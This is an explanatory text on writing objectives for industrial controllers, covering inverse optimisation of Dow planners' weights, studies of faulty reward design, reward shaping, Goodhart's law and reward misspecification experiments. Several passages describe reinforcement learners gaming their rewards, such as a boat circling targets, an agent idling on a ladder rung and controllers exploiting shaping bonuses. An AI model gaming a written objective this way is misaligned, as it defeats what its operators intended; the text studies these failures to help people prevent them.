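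In one experiment, 336 people choosing a flat used the trade-off method, stating how much of one goal would exactly compensate for a given amount of another. The resulting weights depended on whether the questions compared every goal with the most important one or with the least important one. Using both kinds of comparison reduced the bias. A plant team can do a similar quick check by asking for the same trade-off from two directions and seeing whether the implied trade-off rates agree.

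Whichever method a team uses, its questions should state the amounts on both sides of the trade-off. Few people would enjoy answering such questions, but they would know what they were comparing. For example, Keeney asks whether it is worth 30 million dollars to cut the yearly chance that an offshore platform fails from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

### Working backwards from past plans

Experts may regularly make trade-offs that they can't state. Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, which studies a Dow plant that makes eight products on a single production unit. The plant always makes the products in the same order, and the planners decide how long to run each one. A run of one product is called a campaign, and a full round of products is called a cycle.

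The researchers began by interviewing a planner. Drawing up a list of goals turned out to be fairly easy, but how far the planners favoured one goal over another remained unclear. The team turned the list into seven cost terms:

- the cost of holding stock
- stock below the desired range at the start of a campaign
- stock above the desired range at the start of a campaign
- stock below the desired range at the end of a campaign
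- stock above the desired range at the end of a campaign
- cycles shorter or longer than the desired length
- gaps in production

The total cost of a plan is the sum of αₖρₖCₖ over the seven terms. Cₖ is the amount of term k in the plan, ρₖ is a scaling factor that the researchers calculate beforehand to bring the terms to a similar size, and αₖ is the unknown weight. The team already knew the constraints, such as making only one product at a time.

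Ordinary optimisation starts from the weights and finds the best plan. Inverse optimisation starts from the plans and looks for weights under which they would have been the best available, or close to it. In outline, it has four steps:

1. Choose trial weights.
2. For each past plan, find the cheapest plan under those weights that the planner could have made with the same orders and stock.
3. Subtract its cost from the cost of the planner's actual plan. The difference, εᵢ, is zero if nothing cheaper was possible.
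4. Add up the differences, and look for the weights that make the total as small as possible.

Dixit and colleagues write this as:

minimise Σᵢ εᵢ + λ‖c‖₁, subject to c·xᵢ − c·x ≤ εᵢ for every past plan i and every feasible plan x, with εᵢ ≥ 0.

Here xᵢ is the planner's plan and c is the list of cost coefficients, which contains the weights. The second term penalises the size of the coefficients, which pushes unnecessary ones to zero. The researchers must also rule out setting all the coefficients to zero, since every plan would then have zero cost and fit perfectly.

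There are far too many feasible plans to check one by one, so the program starts with a short list of rival plans and finds the weights that best fit that list. It then solves the planning problem under those weights to see whether a cheaper rival exists. If one does, the program adds it to the list and repeats the process, for up to 20 rounds in the Dow study.

The heating plant example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a start is priced at 1 euro and a degree-hour at an unknown w euros. On Monday the manager chooses Plan A, which costs 102 euros in total, over Plan B, which costs 86 + 3w. If w is below 5.33, her choice costs 16 − 3w euros more than Plan B; otherwise it is optimal. On Tuesday she accepts 2 degree-hours of cold to save 16 euros, with the same number of starts. If w is above 8, this costs 2w − 16 euros more than the alternative; otherwise it is optimal. Both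 decisions are therefore optimal at any w from 5.33 to 8 euros.

### What the Dow planners' weights showed

Dow supplied 70 past plans, each covering 200 time periods. The researchers used 50 to infer the weights and 20 to test them, and repeated this with five random splits. They compared a version with only the holding cost, a version that added the four stock terms, and a version with all seven terms. Predictions of stock levels improved at each step. The version with only the holding cost predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept.

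In the full version, holding cost received a weight of zero, although it was the only term the company could readily express in money and the one most production models would start with. An expert planner explained that planners never calculate it. They manage stock through the desired ranges, which already balance the cost of storage against the risk of running out. In Keeney's terms, the ranges are means objectives, and adding holding cost might have counted the same concern twice.

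The zero weight might mean "small" rather than "none", because the penalty on coefficients pushes weak terms to zero. An optimiser with these weights would also not respond to a rise in storage costs unless somebody changed the ranges.

The researchers drew eleven hypotheses from the inferred weights and the pattern of errors, and asked the expert planner about each. The last five came from looking at different parts of the planning horizon and at different products.

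| Hypothesis | Planner's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Planners don't directly consider holding costs | True |
| 2. Avoiding too little stock matters more than avoiding too much | True |
| 3. Stock at the end of a campaign gets more attention than at the start | False |
| 4. Consistent cycle lengths are important | True |
| 5. Planners strongly want to reduce downtime | True |
| 6. Planners carefully balance fewer gaps against stock targets | False |
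| 7. Planners focus more on the earlier periods | True |
| 8. Avoiding low stock matters more in the earlier periods | True |
| 9. Consistent cycle lengths matter more in the later periods | True |
| 10. Stock at the start of a campaign gets more attention than at the end | True |
| 11. Planners focus on some products more than others | True |

Hypothesis 3 came from a higher weight on low stock at the end of a campaign than at the start. The planner said that planners look at both, and that if anything the start matters more. They update the plan regularly, so they still have time to change how a campaign ends. When the researchers divided the horizon into four parts and let the weights differ between them, the start received the higher weight, especially in the earlier parts, which led to hypothesis 10. Using a single set of weights for the whole horizon had therefore put the two priorities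 in the wrong order.

Hypothesis 6 came from the weight on production gaps, which was similar to the weight on cycle length and lower than the weights on low stock. It implied that planners would sometimes idle the plant to keep stock in range. The expert said planners almost never consider this, even when stocks are expensive. But the past plans contained a few short gaps, and a very high penalty would have made those plans look like bad mistakes, so the fitted penalty was moderate. Dixit and colleagues don't know what caused the gaps but suggest it may have been outside events. An optimiser using the inferred weight might shut the plant for reasons no planner would accept.

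The comparison behind hypothesis 6 also depends on the scaling factors, which the researchers chose to stop large terms from dominating. Different factors would change the size of each weight, and possibly which weight looks larger. The problem of ranges therefore still arises when nobody asks the expert for a number.

Confirming nine of the eleven hypotheses is less impressive than it sounds. The planner had already given the answer to hypothesis 10 when rejecting hypothesis 3. Hypotheses 4 and 5 restate goals that a planner had named in the first interview and would be unlikely to deny. Hypothesis 11 is true in general, but nobody said whether the inferred weights favoured the right products. Dixit and colleagues point out that a high weight could instead mean that the forecasts regularly underestimate demand for that product. The two rejections are probably the most useful result, since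 each exposed a specific error that the researchers could investigate.

### Assumptions behind the inference

Inverse optimisation assumes that past decisions were good, with some allowance for error. The planners' decisions at Dow only partly meet this condition. In response to hypothesis 7, the expert confirmed that the planners don't put much effort into the later part of a plan, because the forecasts will change and they will revise it anyway. Dow carried out only the first few periods of each of the 70 plans as written. Much of the evidence about the planners' priorities therefore comes from decisions they knew they would revise.

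In the heating plant, a single unusual day can spoil the estimate. Suppose that on Wednesday the manager accepts 4 degree-hours of cold to save only 12 euros because the workshop is closed, and the closure isn't recorded. For any price w above 3 euros per degree-hour, Wednesday's choice costs 4w − 12 euros too much. The total excess cost over the three days is now smallest at w = 3, although the two normal days had put w between 5.33 and 8. At 3 euros, Monday's sensible decision looks like a 7-euro mistake, and nothing in the calculation shows that Wednesday was the unusual day.

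The test on 20 unseen plans can't show whether the planners were right either. It measures how closely the weights reproduce what planners do, so weights that reproduce a bad habit will score better if the habit appears in both the training and the test plans.

Several planners made the Dow plans, but Dixit and colleagues assumed that they all had the same objective. If one planner worries about running out of stock and another about irregular cycles, the pooled weights may describe neither. *Jointly Recovering Destination Attractiveness and Spatial Preference Segments from Observed Tours* (2026), which uses inverse optimisation on trips with several stops, instead allows different groups of travellers to have different preferences. The Dow team could fit each planner separately, but would then have fewer than 70 plans for each.

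Leaving a goal off the list can distort the weights on the others. Holani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show this in *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models*, using an artificial planner whose goals they knew. The planner shared 15 products among three factories to earn the highest total return, but never made more than five products at one factory. The researchers first tried to explain the plans without that limit, using total return and two measures that the planner ignored, and all three received a weight of 1.00. When they added possible limits on the number of products, the weight on total return rose to 48.80 while the other two stayed at 1.00, and the limit of five received a strong weight at every factory.

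Holani and colleagues found a similar effect in about 9,000 real Amazon delivery routes. Drivers tend to finish one group of neighbouring zones before moving to the next. Without a rule for this, the predicted routes crossed between groups 11 to 18% more often than the drivers did, even after the program had learned a separate travel cost for each pair of zones. Adding two grouping rules brought the number of crossings close to the drivers' and improved the route predictions by about 7%. But the program could select these rules only after the researchers had suggested them, and they could suggest them because the pattern was already visible in the zone codes.

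At Dow, the researchers left some business-specific goals out of the published study because they were confidential. The seven remaining weights had to account for any influence those goals had on the plans. The moderate penalty on production gaps may reflect some of that influence. Interviews are therefore still necessary, and the incomplete lists in Bond and colleagues' studies are as much a problem for inverse optimisation as for any other method.

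Different weights can also fit equally well. In the heating plant, every price from 5.33 to 8 euros fits Monday and Tuesday perfectly. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (2026) proves for a class of linear problems that a region of cost coefficients makes the same decision optimal, so seeing that decision again does not narrow the region. Choosing one answer therefore requires another rule. A small penalty on the size of the weights would select 5.33 in the heating plant because it is the lowest price in the range. *Decomposition and Adaptive Sampling for Data-Driven Inverse Linear Optimization* (2020) picks the coefficients closest to a reference that the analyst supplies, which is sensible if the reference is good.

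More data may not solve this. The review *Inverse Optimization* (2021) notes that minimising the extra cost of past decisions is often practical to compute but lacks statistical properties, so there is no general guarantee that more plans will bring the estimate closer to the truth. Dixit and colleagues found that the first five weights kept the same order whether or not the formula included the other two terms. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reversal between hypotheses 3 and 10 is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

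The engineer can learn more about the manager's preferences from one well-chosen question than from another fifty plans. Suppose the engineer offers her a plan that saves 13 euros but adds 2 degree-hours of cold. If she accepts it, her price for a degree-hour is at most 6.50 euros, and if she refuses, it is at least that. She only has to say which of two days she would rather have, without stating a price. Once a system is running, engineers can also calibrate weights this way from operators' comparisons.

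## Does the written reward mean what its authors intended?

An engineer who knows exactly what the expert wants can still write a formula that rewards something else. Researchers can measure how often this happens only where nobody disputes the intended outcome. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small artificial tasks and from published rewards that anyone can check against an obvious preference, such as not wanting a car to crash.

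### Thirty people and a small grid

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 24 reinforcement learning practitioners how they had designed their most recent reward function. Of these, 92% said they had used trial and error, which meant writing a reward, training a controller on it, looking at the behaviour, adjusting the reward and repeating the process.

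The researchers then watched 30 people do this on a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent (the simulated character that the learning program controls) moves around a grid of 16 or 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. On each of 200 steps it can move, eat or drink. It is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

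Participants chose the reward for a step spent in each of four states: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. A correct answer, available from the start, was to give 1 for every step without hunger and 0 for the rest. Participants also chose the learning algorithm and its settings. They had an hour, and the designers of the ten best agents received a bonus of 10 dollars.

Booth and colleagues tested each submitted reward by computing the best policy under it and checking whether that policy kept the agent as well fed as possible. This rules out poor learning as the cause of a failure. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of participants wrote a reward that failed to encode the task, although they had been asked for one that worked in every layout.

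These people knew the aim precisely and had only four numbers to set, so vague goals or a complicated industrial plant can't explain their errors. Nearly all of them (97%) also added hints, such as a reward for not being thirsty, although every available algorithm could learn the task without hints.

Booth and colleagues also report a problem they call overfitting, where a reward works well with one learning algorithm or choice of settings and poorly with others. In a separate experiment without participants, they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the rewards by how much hunger-free time the agents accumulated during training. Changing only the discount factor reshuffled the ranking almost completely. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. One reward led to about 94,300 hunger-free steps out of 400,000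 with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 12,600 with 0.99.

The 68% overfitting figure covers only the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final one worked in the easier layout, 15 of whom overfitted. The threshold for overfitting was also fairly low. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of a participant's rewards with three standard algorithms, and looked for an earlier reward that beat the final one by 20,000 hunger-free steps with at least one algorithm. Over 5,000 runs, that is a difference of four steps in 200. Some gaps were much larger. One participant dropped a reward that scored 138,092 with one algorithm and submitted another that scored 1,031. The 53% figure is more reliable because it doesn't depend on such a threshold.

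### Grades and sums

The participants thought aloud, which gave the researchers a good idea of what went wrong. Most of them (83%) graded each situation by how good it was in itself. They gave the highest number to being neither hungry nor thirsty, the lowest to being both, and something in between to the rest. But the learning program maximises the return, which is the sum of rewards over time, so how long the agent can stay in a situation matters as much as its grade. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything like this.

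One participant submitted a reward of −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only hungry or only thirsty, and 1 for being neither. These values are quite sensible as grades for each state. But an agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.5 on nearly every step while it stays hungry. If it goes to eat, it earns 0.5 a step on the way out, 1 a step for the ten or so steps before it gets thirsty, and −0.05 a step on the way back. By a rough calculation that allows for trips cut short by thirst, going to eat averages about 0.66 a step when the food is three steps away and about 0.39 when it is nine steps away. So the agent feeds itself in the easy layout and stays at the water in the hard one, which is what Booth and colleagues found for this reward. During the session, the participant had said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty "is not the way to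 go", but still submitted one.

Adding up rewards over a run can also have unintended effects when runs can end early. In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox points out that adding the same amount to every step's reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if all runs have the same length. Suppose a heating plant costs 10 euros an hour to run, and the simulation stops whenever the tank overheats. Overheating with 20 hours to go avoids 200 euros of costs, so if the penalty for overheating is only 50 euros, the optimiser gets the highest total reward by letting the tank overheat. The Darmstadt team's reward included a penalty for runs that end early. Such a penalty has to outweigh all the costs avoided by ending early.

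### What driving researchers rewarded

Students might be careless when writing a reward in a spare hour, so it is useful to look at rewards that researchers have published. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors.

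For nine of the ten rewards, they could compare a trajectory in which the car drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Everybody would rather the car stayed parked, but seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher score.

The arithmetic is the same as in the water example. Knox's slides list seven of the formulas. One, from a 2019 paper by Min and colleagues, gives up to 1 point per step for speed and deducts 10 for a collision. A car that crashes after eleven steps at top speed therefore still scores higher than one that never moved.

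A reward can rank these two trajectories correctly and still tolerate far too much risk. In an example from the slides, a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the chance of a crash is p, the expected return from driving is

10 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 10 − 60p.

This is above zero, the return for staying parked, as long as p is below 1/6. A car that crashes on one trip in ten scores 4 on average, so an optimiser would send it out. Few people who wrote "−50" would have agreed to that risk if someone had stated it as a probability. A crash would have to score −9,990 to lower the tolerated risk to one trip in a thousand.

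The probability at which the two options tie is called the indifference point, and Knox and colleagues convert it into a distance per crash. At one crash in six trips, the car completes five 10 km trips for every one that ends halfway, so it drives 55 km per crash. They made this conversion for the nine published rewards and compared the results with estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest reward allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

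One of the nine papers was about a racing game, where crashes hardly matter, and the others were research projects. Their designers may also have kept crash penalties low because a learner penalised too heavily may avoid crashes by never moving. Knox and colleagues answer that designers can start training with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raise the penalty gradually as driving improves. The final reward should still reflect the risk that people would accept.

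The indifference calculation is easy to repeat for a plant. If running a batch under the new controller saves 10 euros and a ruined batch costs 50, then accepting a one-in-six risk of ruining the batch is correct. It becomes a mistake if somebody picked the 50 because it seemed large.

All eight research teams that described their design process had also used trial and error, adjusting the reward until the car's behaviour satisfied them. This probably removed the most spectacular failures, and Knox and colleagues saw no blatant ones in the trained cars. However, a reward adjusted in this way has only been shown to work with the algorithm, amount of training and situations that the team tried.

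### Hints that change the task

Thirteen of the 19 driving papers rewarded behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. This is called reward shaping, and it is used because a learner that starts by acting at random may never find a reward that comes only at the end of a long drive.

A hint is risky because it carries its own reward or penalty, and the optimiser can improve its score on the hint without doing what the hint was for. A penalty on changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe two older cases in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* in which the learner collected a hint's reward repeatedly. In a boat-racing game that rewarded hitting targets along the course, the boat drove in circles through the same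 targets and never finished the lap. A simulated cyclist that earned reward for moving closer to its goal learned to circle the goal.

The reward for a heating plant's storage tank can go wrong in the same way. To encourage the controller to discover storage, an engineer might add a bonus of 4 euros each time it fills the tank. If filling and emptying the tank once loses heat worth 3 euros, every pointless cycle adds a net 1 euro to the reward.

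Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way around this in 1999, known as potential-based shaping. The engineer gives every state s of the plant a number Φ(s), its potential, which says how promising that state is. For a move from state s to state s′, the learner receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Reaching a promising state earns a bonus, and leaving it costs the bonus again. Over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the hints add up to

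[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. After n steps only two terms remain:

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The starting state is the same whatever the controller does next, so −Φ(s₀) shifts every policy's return by the same amount. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), vanishes if the potential is zero at the end of every run, or if the run is so long that γⁿ shrinks to zero. The policies then keep their order, so the best policy doesn't change.

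For the tank, let Φ be 4 when it is full and 0 when it is empty, and ignore discounting. Filling adds 4 euros to the reward and emptying subtracts 4, so these cancel over a cycle and leave its true loss of 3 euros. But if training runs last a week and the potential is not set to zero at the end, the controller gains 4 euros by finishing with a full tank. If an engineer wants a full tank on Sunday night, that preference belongs in the objective, where the plant manager can see it.

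Knox adds that people often overlook the assumptions behind the original proof. One is that the learner keeps a separate estimate for every state, which is impossible in a large plant. Even correct shaping cannot fix a main reward that is wrong. He advises writing that reward first, without any hints, and keeping the hints in a separate formula. None of the eight closely studied driving papers that used shaping explicitly separated the two.

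### Means treated as ends

Keeney's distinction between means and fundamental objectives came up earlier because confusing the two can count the same benefit twice. Marklund and colleagues show that this confusion can have far worse consequences. A paint shop can illustrate their three-state example.

Most of the time, the shop waits for an order at no cost. In each hour of waiting, there is a 1% chance that an order arrives and the paint booth warms up. A warm booth costs 1 euro an hour. Once the booth is warm, the controller can either paint the batch, which earns 100 euros and returns the shop to waiting, or keep the booth warm. Suppose the engineer reasons that a warm booth leads to painted batches, and scores it at +1 instead of −1.

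| Average per hour | Paint every batch | Keep the booth warm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as written | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Reward as intended | 0.97 | −1.00 |

The policy that scores highest under the written reward warms the booth for the first order and never paints anything. It gets the lowest possible score under the intended reward. A bonus worth a hundredth as much as a painted batch caused this mismatch.

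Marklund and colleagues prove a general version for this three-state example. They write r for the intended reward and V for the value of a state, meaning how much better than average the future looks from there under the best policy. A written reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a change of scale (c) and a constant (k),

c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)·r + β·V, with β above 0 and at most 1.

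Once the prize is large enough and rare enough, the best policy for r̂ earns −1 per step in intended reward, however small the minimum degree of conflation. The paper attributes this to two conditions. The first is that states with high reward are hard to revisit, as when orders are scarce. The second is that a state leading to reward gives low reward itself and is easy to stay in. The theorem covers only one example, but the paper argues from cases that the same conditions cause trouble elsewhere. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for instance, an agent whose reward came from people's judgements of its play had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

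That case matters for anyone who plans to calibrate an objective from operators' comparisons. An operator comparing two short runs will prefer the one that ends with a warm booth because of what she expects to happen next. The standard method of fitting a reward to such choices assumes she judged only what she saw. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the runs are a single step long and she judges by future value, the fitted reward is the value function V plus a constant. With longer runs, it becomes a mixture of reward and value, and a small share of value was enough to stop the paint shop.

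### What discounting does to the task

The discount factor also affects how much risk is acceptable under a given reward. Knox and colleagues did their crash calculations without discounting, as is usual for tasks with a definite end, but nearly all the papers they studied discounted during training.

If a full trip takes 400 steps and a crash comes after 200, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the earlier returns of 10 for success and −50 for a crash to 0.18 and −6.7 at the start of the trip. The tolerated risk of a crash falls from one in six to about one in 38, because the crash comes sooner than the success and is discounted less. In a plant, the benefit often comes before the harm. If a decision saves 10 euros now and causes 50 euros of damage 200 steps later, the damage counts as only 6.7 euros, so the controller will accept it even when it is certain. For a controller that acts every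 three minutes, as in Darmstadt, 200 steps is ten hours.

A discount factor close to 1 creates a separate problem when people give rewards as grades. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people who train an agent this way tend to give more positive rewards than negative ones. If later rewards count almost in full, the agent can then do well by looping through mildly approved states and never finishing the task. Heavier discounting makes the loop less valuable, but it also reduces the value of every distant benefit that the designer wants.

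There may be no single right value for the discount factor. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) observes that nobody has established that a fixed discount factor is a suitable model of human preferences. As a practical compromise, Booth and colleagues suggest defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once to aid learning, and compare this to the discount factor's existing double role. The first version then remains available for judging the result.

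### Would another format help?

If numbers cause the trouble, people could state goals instead. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, tested this with people recruited online, most of whom had never taken an AI course. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video they wrote a goal, which listed the facts that should be true at the end, and a reward, which gave points for certain actions when certain facts were true.

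The researchers expected goals to be correct more often than rewards, but only about 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards. The usual mistake was to list a step as if it were a goal. For example, people wrote that the robot should be holding the suitcase, although it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. When the researchers changed the videos to show which facts stopped being true, 73% of goals and 67% of rewards were correct, though only five people took part. In another variant, with 15 people and one task, 67% were correct in both formats.

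Participants still preferred goals by a wide margin. In the main study, they took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward, and 87% found goals easier to specify. This matters if a busy specialist has to do the writing. The similar accuracy of goals and rewards is harder to apply to a plant, because the agents in these tasks could not get stuck in loops. Many of the faulty rewards described above fail by trapping the agent in a loop, so the study did not test rewards for their most typical failure.

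In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, in which 409 people each used one of four methods to program a simulated household robot.

| Method | What the user writes | Correct programs | Average length in blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Instructions, step by step | 72% | 6.2 |
| Trigger-action | Rules of the form "if this happens, do that" | 68% | 10.2 |
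| Goals only | Goals with a high, medium or low priority | 60% | 2.8 |
| Full specification | Goals, possible actions and relevant facts | 51% | 8.7 |

Stating goals produced the shortest programs, but significantly fewer correct ones than step-by-step instructions. It beat trigger-action rules on tasks with many possible arrangements, such as finding a toy that might be in any room. About half of those who went wrong when stating goals had left out facts or actions that the robot needed. The 51% is weak evidence of how well lay people would set numerical rewards, since nobody in the study wrote any.

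The typical error with goals was the same as in the smaller study. Of the people whose goals-only programs failed, 34% had listed every step instead of the outcome. So people substitute means for ends as readily in words as in numbers, and a simpler format will not stop an engineer from specifying a means, such as a warm booth, instead of the outcome it is meant to achieve.

### Tasks that no step-by-step reward can express

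Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks cannot be expressed by a standard reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One of their examples is always moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the agent's position.

A plant manager might ask the controller to use either boiler but stick to the same one all day. If the state does not record which boiler ran earlier, a reward that makes each boiler a best choice in every hour also makes any mixture of the two a best choice. Adding the earlier boiler choice to what the controller observes fixes this. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward for a given small task or shows that none exists. A real plant has far too many states to list for this procedure, but it is still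 worth asking what the controller would need to remember to meet each of the manager's wishes.

### From toy tasks to plant engineers

None of these studies observed a plant engineer writing an objective. The participants were mostly students of reinforcement learning or lay people recruited online, and they worked on toy tasks for about an hour. The driving papers come closest to professional work, but their authors were researchers. The studies are also not fully independent, since Knox co-wrote the Hungry Thirsty paper and Booth co-wrote the comparison of goals with rewards.

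The percentages from Hungry Thirsty should not be applied to industrial plants. A plant team has months to work, colleagues who will object, and a reference controller to compare with, but its formula is much harder to write. The Darmstadt reward combined several costs and penalties, and a seven-day training run had 3,360 steps, while Hungry Thirsty had only four numbers to set and 200 steps. The Darmstadt team also had no agreed true score that would have exposed a mistake.

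Training in reinforcement learning did not stop people from grading individual steps when they should have been thinking about sums, and that finding does carry over. A plant engineer without that training has no obvious reason to do better, and a facility manager who approves the formula line by line is reading it in the same way that misled the students. Plant objectives do have an advantage, because many of their terms are quantities that people already add up, such as euros, kilowatt-hours and degree-hours. A week's gas bill, for example, is the sum of the hourly costs. The more worrying terms are those that somebody made up to express approval, such as a bonus for a full tank.

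## Why can harder optimisation make the result worse?

Even an objective written entirely in euros and degree-hours can lead an optimiser to a bad result. People who run a plant by hand use only a small part of what the equipment can do, and they correct problems that no sensor records. A proxy that matched the outcome for years did so under those conditions. An optimiser searches a much larger set of options, and the one with the highest score may fall outside the conditions in which anyone has compared the proxy with the outcome.

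Harder optimisation means comparing more options, acting more precisely or training for longer. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the damage depends on how hard the system optimises the proxy, the measure that stands in for the real goal. A measure that is good enough for a monthly report may be inadequate for a controller that compares 100,000 settings every five minutes.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

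Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The plant examples here are invented.

Regressional failure happens because a proxy equals the outcome plus some error. Choosing the highest score therefore favours options whose errors raise their scores, as well as options that are good. Suppose a controller predicts the energy saving of many settings, and the true savings and the prediction errors both have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If both follow a bell curve, settings predicted to save 12 points more than average will save only 6 points more on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of failure as seemingly the easiest to beat, since an engineer can use statistics to shrink the predictions towards the average. Searching harder still improves the result here, but by less than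 predicted.

Harder optimisation can make the result worse if a few errors are enormous. Suppose one plan in 1,000 triggers a fault in the simulator, which then reports an impossibly large saving. An optimiser that compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of encountering such a plan, but one that compares 10,000 will almost certainly encounter one and choose it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends critically on how often there are very large gaps between the measure and the goal. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

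Extremal failure occurs when the optimiser leaves the range in which the proxy and the outcome were correlated. Suppose a paint shop's operators have always kept the oven between 60 and 80 °C, where a shorter drying time indicates better ventilation and a better finish. An optimiser that is set to minimise drying time and allowed to heat the oven to 110 °C will dry the paint faster than ever before but blister it. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure because the behaviour changes sharply, often with little or no warning.

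Causal failure occurs when the proxy and the outcome are related, but changing the proxy does not change the outcome. Pumps that vibrate little tend to have long-lasting bearings, because good lubrication reduces both vibration and wear. An optimiser that penalises vibration can slow the pump down, which lowers the reading without improving the lubrication.

The adversarial kind of failure occurs only when other people have aims of their own. If an optimiser sends more orders to production lines that report less unplanned downtime, line managers may start to record breakdowns as planned maintenance. The optimiser then rewards misreporting, even though its software and sensors work perfectly.

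The remedy depends on which mechanism is at work. Better sensors reduce regressional failure but would not help with the dry bearing. A temperature cap would protect the paint, but managers could still relabel breakdowns.

### What happens to a goal nobody wrote down

All four mechanisms involve a proxy for something the designers had in mind, but an objective can also omit a goal completely. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the written objective contains only some of them. Each attribute has a minimum value. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another.

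Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. To prove this, they consider a final state in which an omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering that attribute slightly would free resources that could be used to raise a scored attribute. This would improve the score, so the state could not have been the best one.

In a hypothetical example, a plant divides ten units of effort between throughput and upkeep. The true value is the square root of the units assigned to throughput plus the square root of those assigned to upkeep, so each extra unit of either adds less value than the last. The written objective includes only throughput.

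| Throughput (written score) | Upkeep | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to 5 units, the score and true value both rise, as the designers hoped. A pilot project that stopped there would show both a higher score and a better plant. Beyond 5 units, the score keeps rising at the same rate, but true value falls. The last unit lowers true value by 0.84, more than the previous four units combined.

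True value cannot fall below 3.16 in this example, because upkeep cannot fall below zero and the plant can survive with none. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited losses. Loosely, changing the world too far in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, typically because every attribute has diminishing returns. The optimiser is then guaranteed to end below any given level of true value if an attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough. A plant comes closer to these conditions if the optimiser can also push upkeep below zero, by running machines past their service dates, and each unit of overdue upkeep does more damage than the one before.

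The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that the objective never changes, the optimiser pursues it to the end, and every goal competes with every other once the resources run out. Many plants can at first improve one goal without harming another. Repairing a leaking steam pipe saves gas and keeps the workshop warmer, so an optimiser that measures only gas use may initially improve comfort by accident. The theorem applies once no such improvements remain.

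Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to keep every omitted attribute unchanged. If the optimiser can do this, any gain in a suitably written score is a true gain, but it is hard to keep many attributes unchanged when nobody has listed them. The other is to change the objective regularly so that it always scores the attributes that matter most at the margin. In the example, when throughput is at 2 units, one more unit of throughput is worth about twice as much as one more unit of upkeep, so the objective should score only throughput. At 5 units the two are worth the same, and the objective should change. This method guarantees improvement only if the optimiser wastes no resources and changes the plant slowly relative to how often the objective is reviewed.

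### Experiments with more capable learners

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a faulty reward does more harm when the learner is more capable. They wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulations, trained controllers on them, and judged the results by a separate "true" reward. Some of the faulty rewards had the wrong weights, some replaced one measure with another, and one measured the right thing over too small an area.

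The researchers mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation.

| Simulation | Fault in the written reward | True reward as the network grew |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No fall |
| Road traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Abrupt fall |
| Road traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Abrupt fall |
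| Road traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Abrupt fall |
| Epidemic | Weight on health too small | No fall |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Abrupt fall |
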